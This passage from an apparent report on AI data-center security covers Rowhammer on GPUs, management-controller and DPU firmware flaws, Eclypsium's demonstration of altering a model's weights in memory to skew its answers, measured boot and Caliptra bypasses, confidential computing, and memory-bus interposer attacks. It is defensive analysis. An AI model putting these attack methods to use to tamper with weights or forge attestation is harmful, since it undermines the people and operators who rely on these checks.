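GPUThor made that advice insufficient. Nvidia now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together and says that ECC alone is not a complete defense, according to a summary of its August notice by OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers. Nvidia also suggests data-center products for systems that need more assurance, which fits the results for HBM but means buying more expensive hardware. Nvidia didn't assign a CVE, because Rowhammer affects DRAM in general, and a driver update can't fully fix it.

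Nvidia also advises operators to watch for unusual numbers of memory errors. This should reveal many attacks, since most flips cause single-bit errors and ECC records each correction. But Lin and colleagues found that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Ordinary programs can also read the counter, so attackers can use it to find weak memory cells.

Lasting protection requires hardware changes, such as stronger error correction or memory that counts how often a program opens each row. Companies that design their own accelerators can plan for these changes in their next chip, but they can't add them to memory already in use. Hu and colleagues also suggest keeping page tables physically apart from users' data, so that a program can't open rows next to the tables. This requires knowing the memory's physical layout, because the researchers found that GDDR6 rows up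 to 15 places apart in address order can disturb each other.

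## Firmware, management controllers and the root of trust

Changes to firmware remain when a server loses power, unlike flipped bits in DRAM, because each device stores its firmware in its own flash memory. An attacker who alters firmware can therefore keep control of a server after its owner has restarted it, erased the drives and reinstalled the operating system.

### Below the operating system

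An AI server contains several small computers besides its main processor. The accelerators, network cards and drives each run their own firmware. The motherboard also has boot firmware, which starts the main processor and loads the operating system. Many AI servers also have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card that has its own processor and operating system and handles networking and encryption for the host.

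The management controller has the widest powers. It has its own network connection and keeps running when the rest of the server is off. Administrators use it to switch the server on and off, open a remote console, start the machine from a disk image stored elsewhere and install new firmware. Security software on the host runs in the layer above and can't monitor what the controller does.

An administrator often has to install clean firmware through the firmware already on the device. If that firmware has been altered, it can skip the update and report that it succeeded.

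Eclypsium tested in 2019 whether such a change could pass from one cloud customer to the next. According to The Register (2019), its researchers rented a whole physical server from SoftLayer, IBM's cloud, and changed the management controller's firmware. They returned the server, tracked it by its serial number and rented it again. IBM had wiped the machine in between, but the changed firmware remained. Eclypsium called the attack Cloudborne. Tech Monitor reports that IBM was said to have started rewriting the firmware between customers, but that Eclypsium still had unauthorized access the day the story came out.

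Cloudborne concerned one type of hardware at one provider seven years ago, so it is weak evidence of how clouds clean their servers today. The underlying problem remains wherever companies rent out whole machines. Eclypsium pointed out that such a machine can pass through dozens of "owners", each with direct control of the hardware. On many servers, the operating system can also command the management controller through an internal channel without a separate password. A customer who rents the whole server administers that operating system and can use the channel unless the provider has closed it.

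### A login flaw in AMI's firmware

Many server makers buy the firmware for their management controllers from a supplier, so one mistake can affect many brands. SecurityWeek reports that controllers with firmware from AMI are in millions of devices, including ones made by Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia.

In March 2025, Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's firmware for server management controllers. The controller accepts some requests from its own server without a password. The firmware identified these requests by an address in the request itself, which the sender could choose. An attacker elsewhere on the network could therefore pass for the server and create an administrator account.

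With that account, an attacker can install malware, alter firmware, damage components by raising their voltage, or restart the server endlessly. Eclypsium gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 for controllers open to the internet and 9.6 for those reachable only from a neighboring network. It confirmed the flaw in firmware for an Asus server and for HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight Nvidia GPUs.

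Eclypsium estimated that the flaw affected more than a dozen manufacturers. It found about 1,000 controllers on the public internet that might be vulnerable, but most management controllers are on internal networks, where such searches don't find them. AMI had patched a similar flaw in 2023, and Eclypsium couldn't tell whether that patch was incomplete or a later change had caused the new flaw. The 2025 fix had to pass from AMI to the server makers and then to the servers' owners, who had to take their machines out of service to install it.

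Eclypsium knew of no attacks at the time. On June 25, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the US government's record of the flaw, gives July 16 as the deadline for federal agencies to fix it. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, this was the first management controller flaw in the catalog. CISA's announcement confirms that the flaw was used, but it names no attackers or victims and so does not show whether AI servers were among the targets.

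Attackers can often use old flaws. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found 36,872 management controllers on the public internet. About two-thirds would send anyone a value computed from an account's password, because of a weakness in a login protocol from 2004. Attackers can then test password guesses on their own computers, so the controller records no failed logins.

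Supermicro, whose servers are common in GPU data centers, gives each controller a random factory password of ten capital letters. There are 26^10 (about 141 trillion) possible passwords, and Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. Lava recovered two such passwords at an American GPU cloud whose policy allowed the test. The provider closed the exposure after Lava reported it.

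In August 2026, HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 more flaws in management controllers from eight vendors. According to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, including Moore's findings raised the share of controllers on internal networks that an attacker could enter without cracking a password from about 12 percent to about a third. runZero is withholding the details of individual flaws while the vendors prepare fixes. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws and nine working exploits in firmware that data centers use.

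Servers with custom accelerators also need a management controller, so designing a new chip doesn't remove this risk. Some of the flaws Moore described are in OpenBMC, open-source firmware used by Google and in Nvidia's BlueField DPUs and Supermicro's newest servers. A cloud company can make such flaws harder to reach. Google Cloud wrote in 2024 that its controllers accept only two encrypted protocols over the network while a machine is on, and that its own hardware relays management traffic for servers designed by other companies. These measures should block network attacks on the 2004 login protocol, but not necessarily attacks from the host.

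### Changing a model's weights in memory

In October 2026, Eclypsium showed how an attacker could use a DPU or management controller to change a model's answers. Scripps News, which carried CNN's report, describes two examples on an Nvidia system. In one, the researchers made a model give a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to the hospital.

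The attacker generally needs access to a network that reaches the DPU or the management controller, and the server's operator must have turned off certain security settings. A DPU can use DMA, so someone who controls it can read and change data in the machine's memory, including the weights. Eclypsium said the attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing. The copy of the weights on disk stays correct, so checking that file wouldn't reveal the change. Reloading the model would undo the change, but an attacker who still controlled the DPU could repeat it.

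An earlier Eclypsium talk, Lyakhov's *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*, showed one way to gain lasting control of a DPU. It described bypassing the check that Nvidia's BlueField-3 makes on its software at startup. The researchers then installed malware that runs before the DPU's operating system and used DMA to attack the host.

Nvidia replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. These protections probably include the IOMMU. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, agreed that the attacks are fundamentally like other DMA attacks but saw no reason to doubt the results. The second reviewer, Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology, called the technique a general way to attack modern infrastructure.

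Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, and its *Technical Blueprint* (2026) advertises firmware monitoring for AI servers, so it has a reason to choose alarming examples. The outside reviews make it unlikely that it exaggerated the technical result. The demonstration doesn't show how many operators leave the necessary protections off, but the GPUThor researchers described servers with the IOMMU off as common on Ubuntu, so the number may not be small.

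Eclypsium says the attack could also apply to other companies' hardware. On custom accelerators, the risk depends largely on what checks restrict the devices that can write to the chip's memory, such as the TPU 8t's network cards.

### How measured boot works

Altered firmware can report false information about itself, so measured boot starts with code that an attacker can't change. The manufacturer fixes this code in the silicon as read-only memory (ROM).

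The method uses a hash function, H, which turns a file of any size into a short number, and a register, M, which holds a running record of everything the chip has started.

1. When the chip powers on, M is zero.
2. Before starting a firmware file f, the code already running computes its hash, H(f).
3. The chip joins this hash to the old value of M and hashes the result. This gives the new value, M′:

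   M′ = H(M || H(f))

The sign || means that one number is written after the other. The code then starts f, which measures the next file in the same way.

Software can add a measurement to the register but can't set it to an arbitrary value. Only a reset clears the register, and a reset also restarts the chip from the ROM.

Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-384, but a much simpler one makes the steps easy to follow. In this example, each firmware file is a four-digit number, and its hash is the remainder when that number is divided by 97. The table shows a chip starting three files, first with all three genuine and then with the second one altered.

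| Stage | Genuine file | Its hash | Register | File after the change | Its hash | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First loader | 1234 | 70 | 70 | 1234 | 70 | 70 |
| 2. Main firmware | 5678 | 52 | 68 | 5700 | 74 | 90 |
| 3. Operating system loader | 9012 | 88 | 1 | 9012 | 88 | 67 |

At the second stage, for example, the register holds 70 and the genuine file's hash is 52. Joining them gives 7052, and dividing that by 97 leaves a remainder of 68. The third file is the same in both cases, but the register ends at 67 instead of 1 because its value depends on every earlier step. With this simple hash, an attacker could easily find another file with the same result, such as 5775, but no one knows how to do that with SHA-384.

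A remote checker can now request the chip's measurements by sending it a random number. The chip signs that number together with the register's value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The signature shows which chip produced the reply, and the random number stops an attacker from reusing an old one. The server also sends a list of the individual hashes.

In the example, the checker receives a signed 67 and the list 70, 74, 88. It repeats the calculation and gets 67, which confirms that the list is accurate. But 74 isn't the hash of any approved firmware. If the altered firmware sent the old list (70, 52, 88) instead, the calculation would give 1, which doesn't match the signed value. In either case, the checker can refuse to send the server any prompts or decryption keys. The hash alone doesn't show whether an attacker or an ordinary update changed the firmware, so someone has to keep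 the list of approved hashes current.

Measured boot only records what the chip starts, while secure boot refuses to start firmware without a valid signature. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust inside a chip, does both. According to its ROM specification (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*), the manufacturer and the chip's owner both sign a short header. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, which contains the hash of each firmware file, so the signatures protect the table and every file. Caliptra also compares the firmware's version number with a minimum stored in fuses, which are one-time switches in the silicon. This check can stop an insider from installing an old version with a known flaw.

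Caliptra keeps its measurements in two registers. It clears one at each firmware update and keeps adding to the other, so a verifier can tell whether the chip ran different firmware earlier. Both registers also record whether debugging is on, because debugging can expose a customer's data.

Attestation identifies firmware but doesn't show that it is safe. AMI's flawed firmware was genuine, so it would have produced the expected hash. Attestation also wouldn't have revealed Eclypsium's changes to the weights, which happened in memory after the server started.

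### Titan, the Nitro security chip and Caliptra

Google and Amazon each designed a separate security chip for their servers, while Caliptra is built into another chip. The three designs overlap, but each addresses a somewhat different problem.

Google's Titan chip sits on the motherboard between the flash memory that stores the boot firmware and the devices that start from it, including the management controller and the main processor. According to Google Cloud, trusted boot checks the signature of every boot component and keeps a machine out of production if a check fails. Titan can also block versions that Google has withdrawn. On Google's latest motherboards, one working Titan chip is enough to restore the rest of the machine. These checks directly address Cloudborne, because firmware altered by one customer should fail them before the next customer uses the machine.

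Amazon's Nitro security chip is on the motherboard. According to Amazon, it prevents the host's main processor from writing to the memory that stores firmware, so even a customer who rents a whole server can't change the firmware. Amazon installs updates through separate hardware that customers don't control. Amazon's Trainium servers also use the Nitro system.

Caliptra is a root of trust built into the processor, accelerator or other chip that it protects. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022, and anyone can read the design (Bryankel, 2025, *Caliptra 2.1*, Microsoft Azure blog). Version 2.1 uses about 1.6 million logic gates, a small addition to an accelerator with billions of transistors. About 62 percent of those gates perform cryptography or handle keys.

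Putting the root of trust inside the chip helps protect it from attackers with physical access. They can tamper with the slow connection between a separate security chip and the flash memory, but can't easily reach connections inside the silicon. The main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, covers attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage, but not those who open its package.

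Caliptra's core measures firmware and signs the results. It leaves updates and recovery to a larger version of the design, the Caliptra subsystem, or to a separate chip on the motherboard. Google uses Titan and Caliptra together and lists TPUs among the chips where Caliptra is useful. It is unclear which TPU generations contain Caliptra, or whether Microsoft's Maia does.

| | Titan | Nitro security chip | Caliptra |
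|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Google's motherboards | Amazon's motherboards | Inside the chip it protects |
| Main task | Checks firmware before devices start | Blocks changes to stored firmware | Measures firmware and signs the result |
| Can outsiders study the design? | Partly; Google uses the open-source OpenTitan project | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | Exposed connections on the motherboard | Outsiders depend on Amazon's account of it | One mistake can affect many companies' chips |

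### Firmware swapped after the check

In August 2026, the Caliptra project disclosed a flaw that let a chip run one piece of firmware while attesting to another. NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) places it in the ROM code that handles firmware updates without a full restart.

During such an update, the new firmware sits in a staging area, a stretch of memory outside Caliptra's core. The ROM code checks the file and then loads it into Caliptra's own instruction memory. The chip's hardware settings specify the staging area's address, but the ROM code accepted a different address without checking it against those settings. An attacker could direct the ROM code to memory they could change, wait for the genuine file to pass the check and replace it before Caliptra loaded it.

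Measured boot assumes that the chip runs the same file f that it hashes. Here the chip computed H(f) from the genuine file and then ran a different one. In the three-stage example, the chip would run file 5700 while the register still ended at 1. The signature would be valid and the list of hashes would match, so a remote checker would find nothing wrong. Nvidia's Container Toolkit had a similar gap between check and use, but Caliptra's flaw was harder to detect because it also made the evidence of the check misleading.

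The attack is hard to carry out. It works only on chips with the Caliptra subsystem, which adds a second controller called the MCU to manage updates and other security tasks. The attacker must already control the MCU's firmware, and the MCU must be able to write to unprotected memory that Caliptra can read. The Caliptra project therefore rated the flaw 5.6 out of 10.

That score may understate how much the flaw matters to anyone who relies on attestation. An attacker who controls the MCU already has a lot of power over the chip, but a working root of trust should still be able to expose them. To protect Caliptra's most valuable secrets, its designers assume that an attacker controls all the changeable code on the chip. This flaw let such an attacker take over Caliptra's firmware too and still pass a remote check.

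Another flaw may have made the MCU easier to take over. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) describes CVE-2026-5818, a coding error that let someone with high privileges bypass Caliptra's check of new MCU firmware. The Caliptra project disclosed it in June and rated its severity 7.2. Caliptra 2.1.0 had both flaws, one in its ROM and the other in its runtime firmware, so an attacker could perhaps have used the June flaw to prepare for the August one.

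CVE-2026-11835 affects ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1, and Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists version 2.1.2 as unaffected. To fix this kind of flaw, the ROM code can either reject any address outside the protected staging area or copy the file into memory that no other device can change and then check the copy.

The new ROM helps only chips that manufacturers haven't made yet. NCC Group (2023), which reviewed an earlier version of Caliptra, describes the ROM as immutable, which protects it from attackers but also prevents the owner from repairing it. Owners of affected chips have to prevent the attack by keeping the MCU's firmware secure and, if the chip allows it, blocking the MCU's access to the memory involved. Probably few affected chips are in use, since Microsoft introduced Caliptra 2.1 only in October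 2025 and new chips take years to develop. A checker that receives a report from an affected chip needs evidence beyond the firmware hash that the MCU is secure.

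## Keeping data secret from the cloud operator

Attestation shows a customer which firmware and software a machine is running, but it doesn't stop the machine's administrator from reading the data inside. Confidential computing combines attestation with hardware isolation to prevent that. It protects data while a chip is processing it, whereas ordinary encryption protects data on disks and networks.

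### What the promise covers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how to apply confidential computing to AI models. The model's owner wants to hide the weights, the user wants to hide prompts and answers, and the service provider wants to host both without being able to read either. The paper assumes an attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment, including the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the network and the storage. That attacker could be an intruder, a dishonest employee or the provider itself.

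The paper takes its definitions from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The consortium aims to make reading the protected data no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". This is a weaker goal than making theft impossible, because it only requires theft to be too expensive.

The promise does not cover availability, since anyone who controls the host can switch the machine off. Chipmakers also exclude many side channels. For example, a research tool called TDXRay lets a host trace which parts of memory a protected virtual machine is using on an Intel processor. In a notice titled *TDXRay*, AMD classes such techniques as known and outside the protection it promises for its own processors.

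The promise also doesn't cover what the program inside the protected environment does with the data. If the program sends every prompt to an outside log, the prompts will leak even though attestation correctly identifies the program. Someone has to read the program's source code and confirm that the running version comes from that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a build process that produces exactly the same file every time, so that each party can compile the code and compare the results.

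*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the administrator of a Kubernetes cluster can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. The paper's system gives decryption keys only to an application that has passed attestation, not to the whole virtual machine, and turns off the functions for copying out its memory.

### Two ways to include the accelerator

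Isolating part of the host's processor doesn't protect an accelerator, which is a separate device. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs that extend the protection to the accelerator.

In one design, the accelerator has its own trusted execution environment. It receives encrypted data, decrypts it in its private memory and encrypts the answer before sending it out. It also turns off debugging tools and performance counters while it works. In the stricter version, only the accelerator can use the key, so the host passes along data it can't read and needs no protected environment. In the other version, a protected program on the host decrypts the data, prepares it and encrypts it again for the accelerator. This fits better with existing serving software, which splits prompts into tokens on the host, but it adds the host's processor to the trusted computing base.

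The alternative is to connect an ordinary accelerator to a protected area of the processor. Either the processor or hypervisor ensures that only the protected area can use the accelerator, or the provider treats a whole virtual machine as the protected area and places the accelerator inside it. This works with chips that have no confidential mode, but the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the design is not completely secure. Using a whole virtual machine also means protecting an entire operating system.

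The paper treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves the links between accelerators out of its scope.

The security of both designs also depends on who controls the key that decrypts the weights. The weights arrive encrypted, and the protected program requests the key by sending a key service its attestation report, which includes a newly created public key. If the report is correct, the service encrypts the decryption key with that public key, so only the protected program can read it. A cloud provider that runs the key service could skip this check and decrypt the weights itself. An intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account could do the same by editing the service's rules. The owner can avoid this by running the key service on its own machines or inside the protected environment, but both are harder to build. The service also has to reject old versions of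 the program, or an attacker could start one with a known flaw and request the key.

### Nvidia's confidential GPUs

Nvidia publishes few details about the confidential mode it introduced with its H100 GPU, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how the mode works from driver code, patents and experiments. The GPU has its own protected environment but depends on a second one on the host, a confidential virtual machine. The host's processor encrypts this machine's memory and blocks the hypervisor from accessing it, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

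At startup, Nvidia's driver inside the virtual machine and a control processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it. Of these, 32 are for the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU, with separate keys for each engine and each direction.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so Nvidia's software encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary host memory, which the provider can read. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has changed it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Answers return the same way. A counter changes the encryption for every message, so an old message fails the check if the host sends it again.

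A firewall also blocks the host from accessing the protected region and most of the GPU's control registers. The researchers tried to read about 4.2 million register positions. In normal mode, 7.94 percent returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 (0.02 percent) did, and Nvidia has not published what most of those registers do.

For attestation, Nvidia burns a secret key into each GPU during manufacturing. The GPU uses that key to certify a second key, which it uses to sign a report containing up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. The customer's software checks a chain of certificates that ends with Nvidia's own. It also checks Nvidia's servers for withdrawn certificates and for the measurements to expect.

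Gu and colleagues examined six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the route for control commands, the GPU encrypts the contents but leaves the labels around them readable. A hostile host can follow the activity and may be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. On another route, the time a transfer takes reveals roughly how large it is. The commands that erase GPU memory are signed, but the signal that reports the erasure as finished is unprotected. These flaws weaken the isolation, but none exposed a prompt or a weight.

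The remaining route is CUDA, which carries the user's data and the model's weights. Nvidia keeps this software closed, so the researchers could only infer how it protects the data. They found no flaw in this route, the most important one, but couldn't confirm that it is safe. They also tested only one H100 at a time, because their server didn't support confidential mode across several GPUs. The results therefore don't cover models that need more than one.

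The protection also slows the model down. Schambach and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an H200, both in confidential mode and in an ordinary virtual machine. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 63 percent when the model handled one request at a time and by 35 percent when it handled 64 together. Busy services are closer to the second case, but losing about a third of throughput is still a strong reason to leave the protection off for data that doesn't need it.

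### Google's hardened TPU platform

Google's Private AI Compute service uses AMD's SEV-SNP for work on ordinary processors, while the Gemini model runs on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the platform's security as comparable to that of a typical trusted execution environment, and says the necessary hardware first appeared in the sixth TPU generation, Trillium.

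A request passes along a chain of checks on its way from the phone to the TPU:

1. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address from Google. The request carries an anonymous token in place of the user's identity, which makes it hard for an insider to single out one person.
2. The phone opens an encrypted connection to a frontend server. It continues only if the server can prove that it holds a key that Google gives to machines that have passed attestation.
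3. The frontend opens encrypted connections to the other services and to the model servers on the TPU platform. The machines at both ends check each other's credentials first.

Google issues those credentials only if a machine's measurements match an internal Google list. The measurements start from the Titan security chip and cover everything from the first changeable code to the operating system. The phone directly checks only the frontend, and relies on the frontend and Google's credentials for the rest of the chain, including the TPU.

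Google bans command-line access to these machines, even in an emergency. Logs, monitoring data and copies of memory saved when software crashes can't leave the system unless a rule permits it. These restrictions matter more than they would on an Nvidia system because Google's design, as described, relies less on encryption around the accelerator. Google lists memory encryption among the service's defenses but doesn't say whether it covers the TPU's own memory.

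Outsiders can check only part of this. Google publishes a hash of each server program before using it, so outsiders could tell that a program has changed but not what it does. An outside firm has reviewed the design. As of November 2025, Google planned to let independent experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so. Without that inspection, the chain protects well against a single dishonest employee, who would have to defeat several systems at once. It protects less well against a decision by Google as a company, because Google writes the list of approved software and runs the service that enforces it.

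### Amazon's Nitro System

On a conventional server, an administrator can log in to the host and read the memory of the virtual machines on it. Amazon's Nitro System has no such login. According to AWS, its staff have no way to access customers' virtual machines or the data they send to an accelerator. The promise applies to every virtual machine on Nitro, including those with Trainium chips, and customers don't have to change their code. It is also in AWS's service terms, so breaking it would be a breach of contract.

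Nitro removes the tools that an administrator would use to reach memory, whereas encryption makes the contents unreadable to someone who reaches it. AWS also encrypts memory on its recent servers, but the processor automatically decrypts it for software with permission to read it. This encryption protects data if someone steals a memory module, but it doesn't keep out the hypervisor. Customers who want protection from the hypervisor can choose virtual machines with SEV-SNP, which have their own encryption keys.

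With Nitro alone, Amazon's hypervisor stays in the trusted computing base, and a flaw or a malicious update there could expose data. Outsiders also can't easily verify that Amazon has no tool for accessing customer data. Amazon's evidence includes an outside review and a mathematical proof covering part of its hypervisor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that even when a provider's staff can't log in to a customer's machines, the provider typically keeps administrative controls for shutting down, copying or reconfiguring them.

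| | Nvidia's confidential GPUs | Google's hardened TPU platform | Amazon's Nitro System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main barrier to the operator | Encrypted transfers and a firewall around GPU memory | Only approved software runs, with no command line | No tool for reading customers' memory |
| Who checks the machine | The customer, using Nvidia's certificates and measurements | The phone checks the frontend; Google's systems check the TPUs | The customer can check their own virtual machine; Amazon checks what lies beneath |
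| Companies to trust | Nvidia, and Intel or AMD | Google and AMD | Amazon, and the processor's maker |

Microsoft offers confidential virtual machines on Azure, but it is unclear whether a Maia accelerator can be part of one.

### Why customers still have to trust the chip's maker

None of these systems removes the maker of the chip from the trusted computing base. The argument that no such system can do so has four premises:

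1. To run a model, a chip needs the prompt and the weights in unencrypted form.
2. The maker decides how the chip handles them and could build in a hidden way to copy them.
3. A distant customer knows the chip mainly through its attestation report, and the maker installed or certified the key that signs it. A chip with a hidden function could sign the same report as an honest one.
4. The customer has no other practical way to rule out a hidden function.

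Anyone who sends data to the chip therefore relies on the maker to be honest and to stop others from tampering with the design or the factory. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that an attacker who can alter a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. It recommends X-rays, electrical tests and trials of sample chips. These can catch some changes, but they can't prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains nothing extra. Publishing the design, as the Caliptra project does, lets outsiders look for flaws but doesn't show that the factory built that design.

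The conclusion is less alarming when the chip's maker and the data center's operator are different companies. A hidden function in the chip has to get the data out, and Nvidia doesn't control the network in a Microsoft data center, so it would probably need an accomplice there or a second flaw. Google and Amazon each design the accelerator and run the data center, so this separation is missing.

Fully homomorphic encryption challenges the first premise because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. In a very simple version for addition, suppose a phone uses a server to add 7 and 12. The phone adds the secret numbers 50 and 30 to them and sends 57 and 42. The server returns 99, and the phone subtracts 80 to get 19. The server never receives the real values. A language model also needs multiplication, which mixes the secret numbers with the data in ways that simple subtraction can't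 undo. Real schemes can handle this, but each step adds noise, and the server has to do a lot of extra work to stop the noise from ruining the result. A model performs billions of multiplications for each token. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the technique was not yet mature enough for AI models at the necessary scale and speed. If it becomes fast enough, users could hide their prompts from the maker of the cloud's chips, though they would still have to trust the maker of the phone that encrypts them.

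Multi-party computation instead splits the data between computers, so that no single chip holds all of it. The number 7, for example, might be split into 57 on one server and −50 on another. In practice the shares are random numbers from a huge range, so one share alone reveals nothing. Each server can add its own shares, but multiplying requires the servers to exchange messages over a network far slower than an accelerator's memory. Users no longer have to trust a single hardware maker, but they still have to trust that the owners or makers of the different machines won't combine their shares.

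### Cheap attacks on server memory

Three attacks in 2025 tested whether data stays secret from someone with physical access to the server. All three use an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and the motherboard to access the traffic between them. The equipment costs under $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap (The Hacker News, 2025). Both attacks work on servers with the older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) then showed that an attack costing less than $1,000 works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier research had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000.

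The cause is the way server processors encrypt memory. If K is the key, a the address and P the data, the encrypted value is:

C = E(K, a, P)

The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program writes "yes", "no" and "yes" to one address, an observer sees X, Y and X, and can tell that the first and third values match. Anyone who learns what X stands for can then read every later X at that address without the key. Nvidia avoids this in transfers to the GPU by including a counter that changes each time. Early versions of Intel's technology for PCs also had stronger protection, but they covered at most a few hundred megabytes. Servers need to encrypt a terabyte or more, and Intel gave up the stronger method to make that practical.

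The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a dishonest cloud operator has both. The researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then use the key to sign reports identifying any computer as a protected Intel machine.

The researchers used this to defeat Nvidia's confidential mode without breaking into a GPU. Nvidia's attestation reports didn't identify the virtual machine that the GPU was serving, so the researchers could present a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own. With that report and the forged Intel report, they ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any protection, while making them appear protected even to a user who checked every signature.

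The chipmakers did not dispute the results. Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the method extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but repeats that such attacks are out of scope. Replying to the two earlier attacks, Intel wrote that its memory encryption gives only limited secrecy against someone with physical access and doesn't protect against changed or repeated data. An optional mode on newer processors helps against Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said an update can't change the encryption in existing chips. AMD plans no fix either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia replied that physical security, combined with protections such as Intel's, reduces the risk.

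The security writer Bruce Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access (Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). The chipmakers do state in their technical papers that the protection excludes physical attacks. But Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD, and Intel*, found more than a dozen organizations that described the protection in confusing or incorrect terms. Nvidia itself had advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers."

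AMD has made at least one exception. In December 2025, it released fixes for a different attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though that attack needs physical access and is also out of scope. AMD could fix it with new firmware, so in practice, whether a chipmaker fixes such an attack may depend on how easily it can.

Schneier's objection is right about the strongest version of the promise, protection from the cloud company itself. The company owns the building and can attach any device to the servers, so customers have to trust its physical security. Confidential computing still works against a dishonest administrator who is far from the servers, or an intruder who arrives over the network. At a large cloud company, guards and cameras also make it difficult for one technician to attach an interposer unnoticed. They wouldn't help if a government ordered the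 company to carry out the attack, a possibility Goodin raises.

The danger is greatest when customers don't know where a server is, because a forged report can be sent from someone's home. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a processor is in a secure data center, or accepting only processors on an approved list. Some of the services they studied have begun to do this. Customers must then trust whoever vouches for the location.

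Custom accelerators don't remove the problem, because the attack targets the host. The accelerator's own memory, inside the chip's package, is much harder to tap, but Google's frontend servers rely on SEV-SNP. The researchers didn't test Google's servers, but they extracted signing keys from an SEV-SNP-protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. An attacker who got a frontend's key this way could perhaps impersonate the frontend, which is the only part of the chain that the phone checks.

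### What the SL5 draft finds missing

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets a much higher bar than today's products. Its attackers are state organizations that can put the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion into a single operation lasting years. The think tank RAND, which devised the scale of security levels behind the standard, asks for protection against physical attacks already at level 4. The draft identifies several gaps in commercial accelerators:

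| What the draft asks for | What current accelerators lack |
|---|---|
| The accelerator itself controls access to its memory | Nvidia's Blackwell depends on the host's processor for this |
| The accelerator runs only signed code, including the small programs that make up a model | Blackwell depends on the host's processor for this check too |
| Tamper protection around the compute cores and memory, which may erase secrets during an attack | Vendors exclude physical attacks from what they promise |
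| Protection against harmful combinations of approved operations | No mechanism in current products |

The last and least familiar gap is that a hostile host can extract the weights by running approved operations in the wrong order. Suppose one operation copies part of the weights into a work area, and another sends the contents of the work area to the host as an answer. Each is harmless in its usual place, but a host that runs the second directly after the first receives that part of the weights, even though all the code has a valid signature. The accelerator's firmware could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved order, as the research design Ascend-CC does. Developers could also merge the operations into larger programs and verify that these leak nothing in any combination, which doesn't require the chipmaker's help but makes the software more complicated.

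The draft also proposes a safeguard that works even if the accelerator's protections fail: hardware that would limit how fast any data can leave the area holding the weights. At 100 kilobits per second, for example, 140 gigabytes of weights would take about 130 days to copy. The draft also requires a network with no outside connections. These restrictions suit a company that uses its most sensitive models internally, but not a public chatbot, which needs internet access and has to send out far more text than the limit would allow.

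## Audits and formal proofs

Customers can't remove the chip's maker from the trusted computing base, but they can ask whether anyone independent has examined the maker's work. This examination is usually a security audit, in which specialists study a product's design or code and report the flaws they find. An audit's value depends on which parts the auditors examine, their access to source code and internal documents, the time they have, and how much of the result the owner publishes.

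People often confuse audits with other kinds of evidence:

| Method | What happens | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Specialists look for any flaw in a design or its code | They found nothing serious in the parts they examined, or the owner fixed what they found |
| Certification | A laboratory compares a product with a fixed list of requirements | The product met the list |
| Test attack | Testers try to break into a running system | These testers failed with the methods they tried |
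| Formal proof | Engineers prove a statement about a mathematical model of the software | The statement is true in every case the model covers |

The SemiAnalysis work on smaller GPU clouds was a series of test attacks rather than an audit, since the team didn't look for new flaws.

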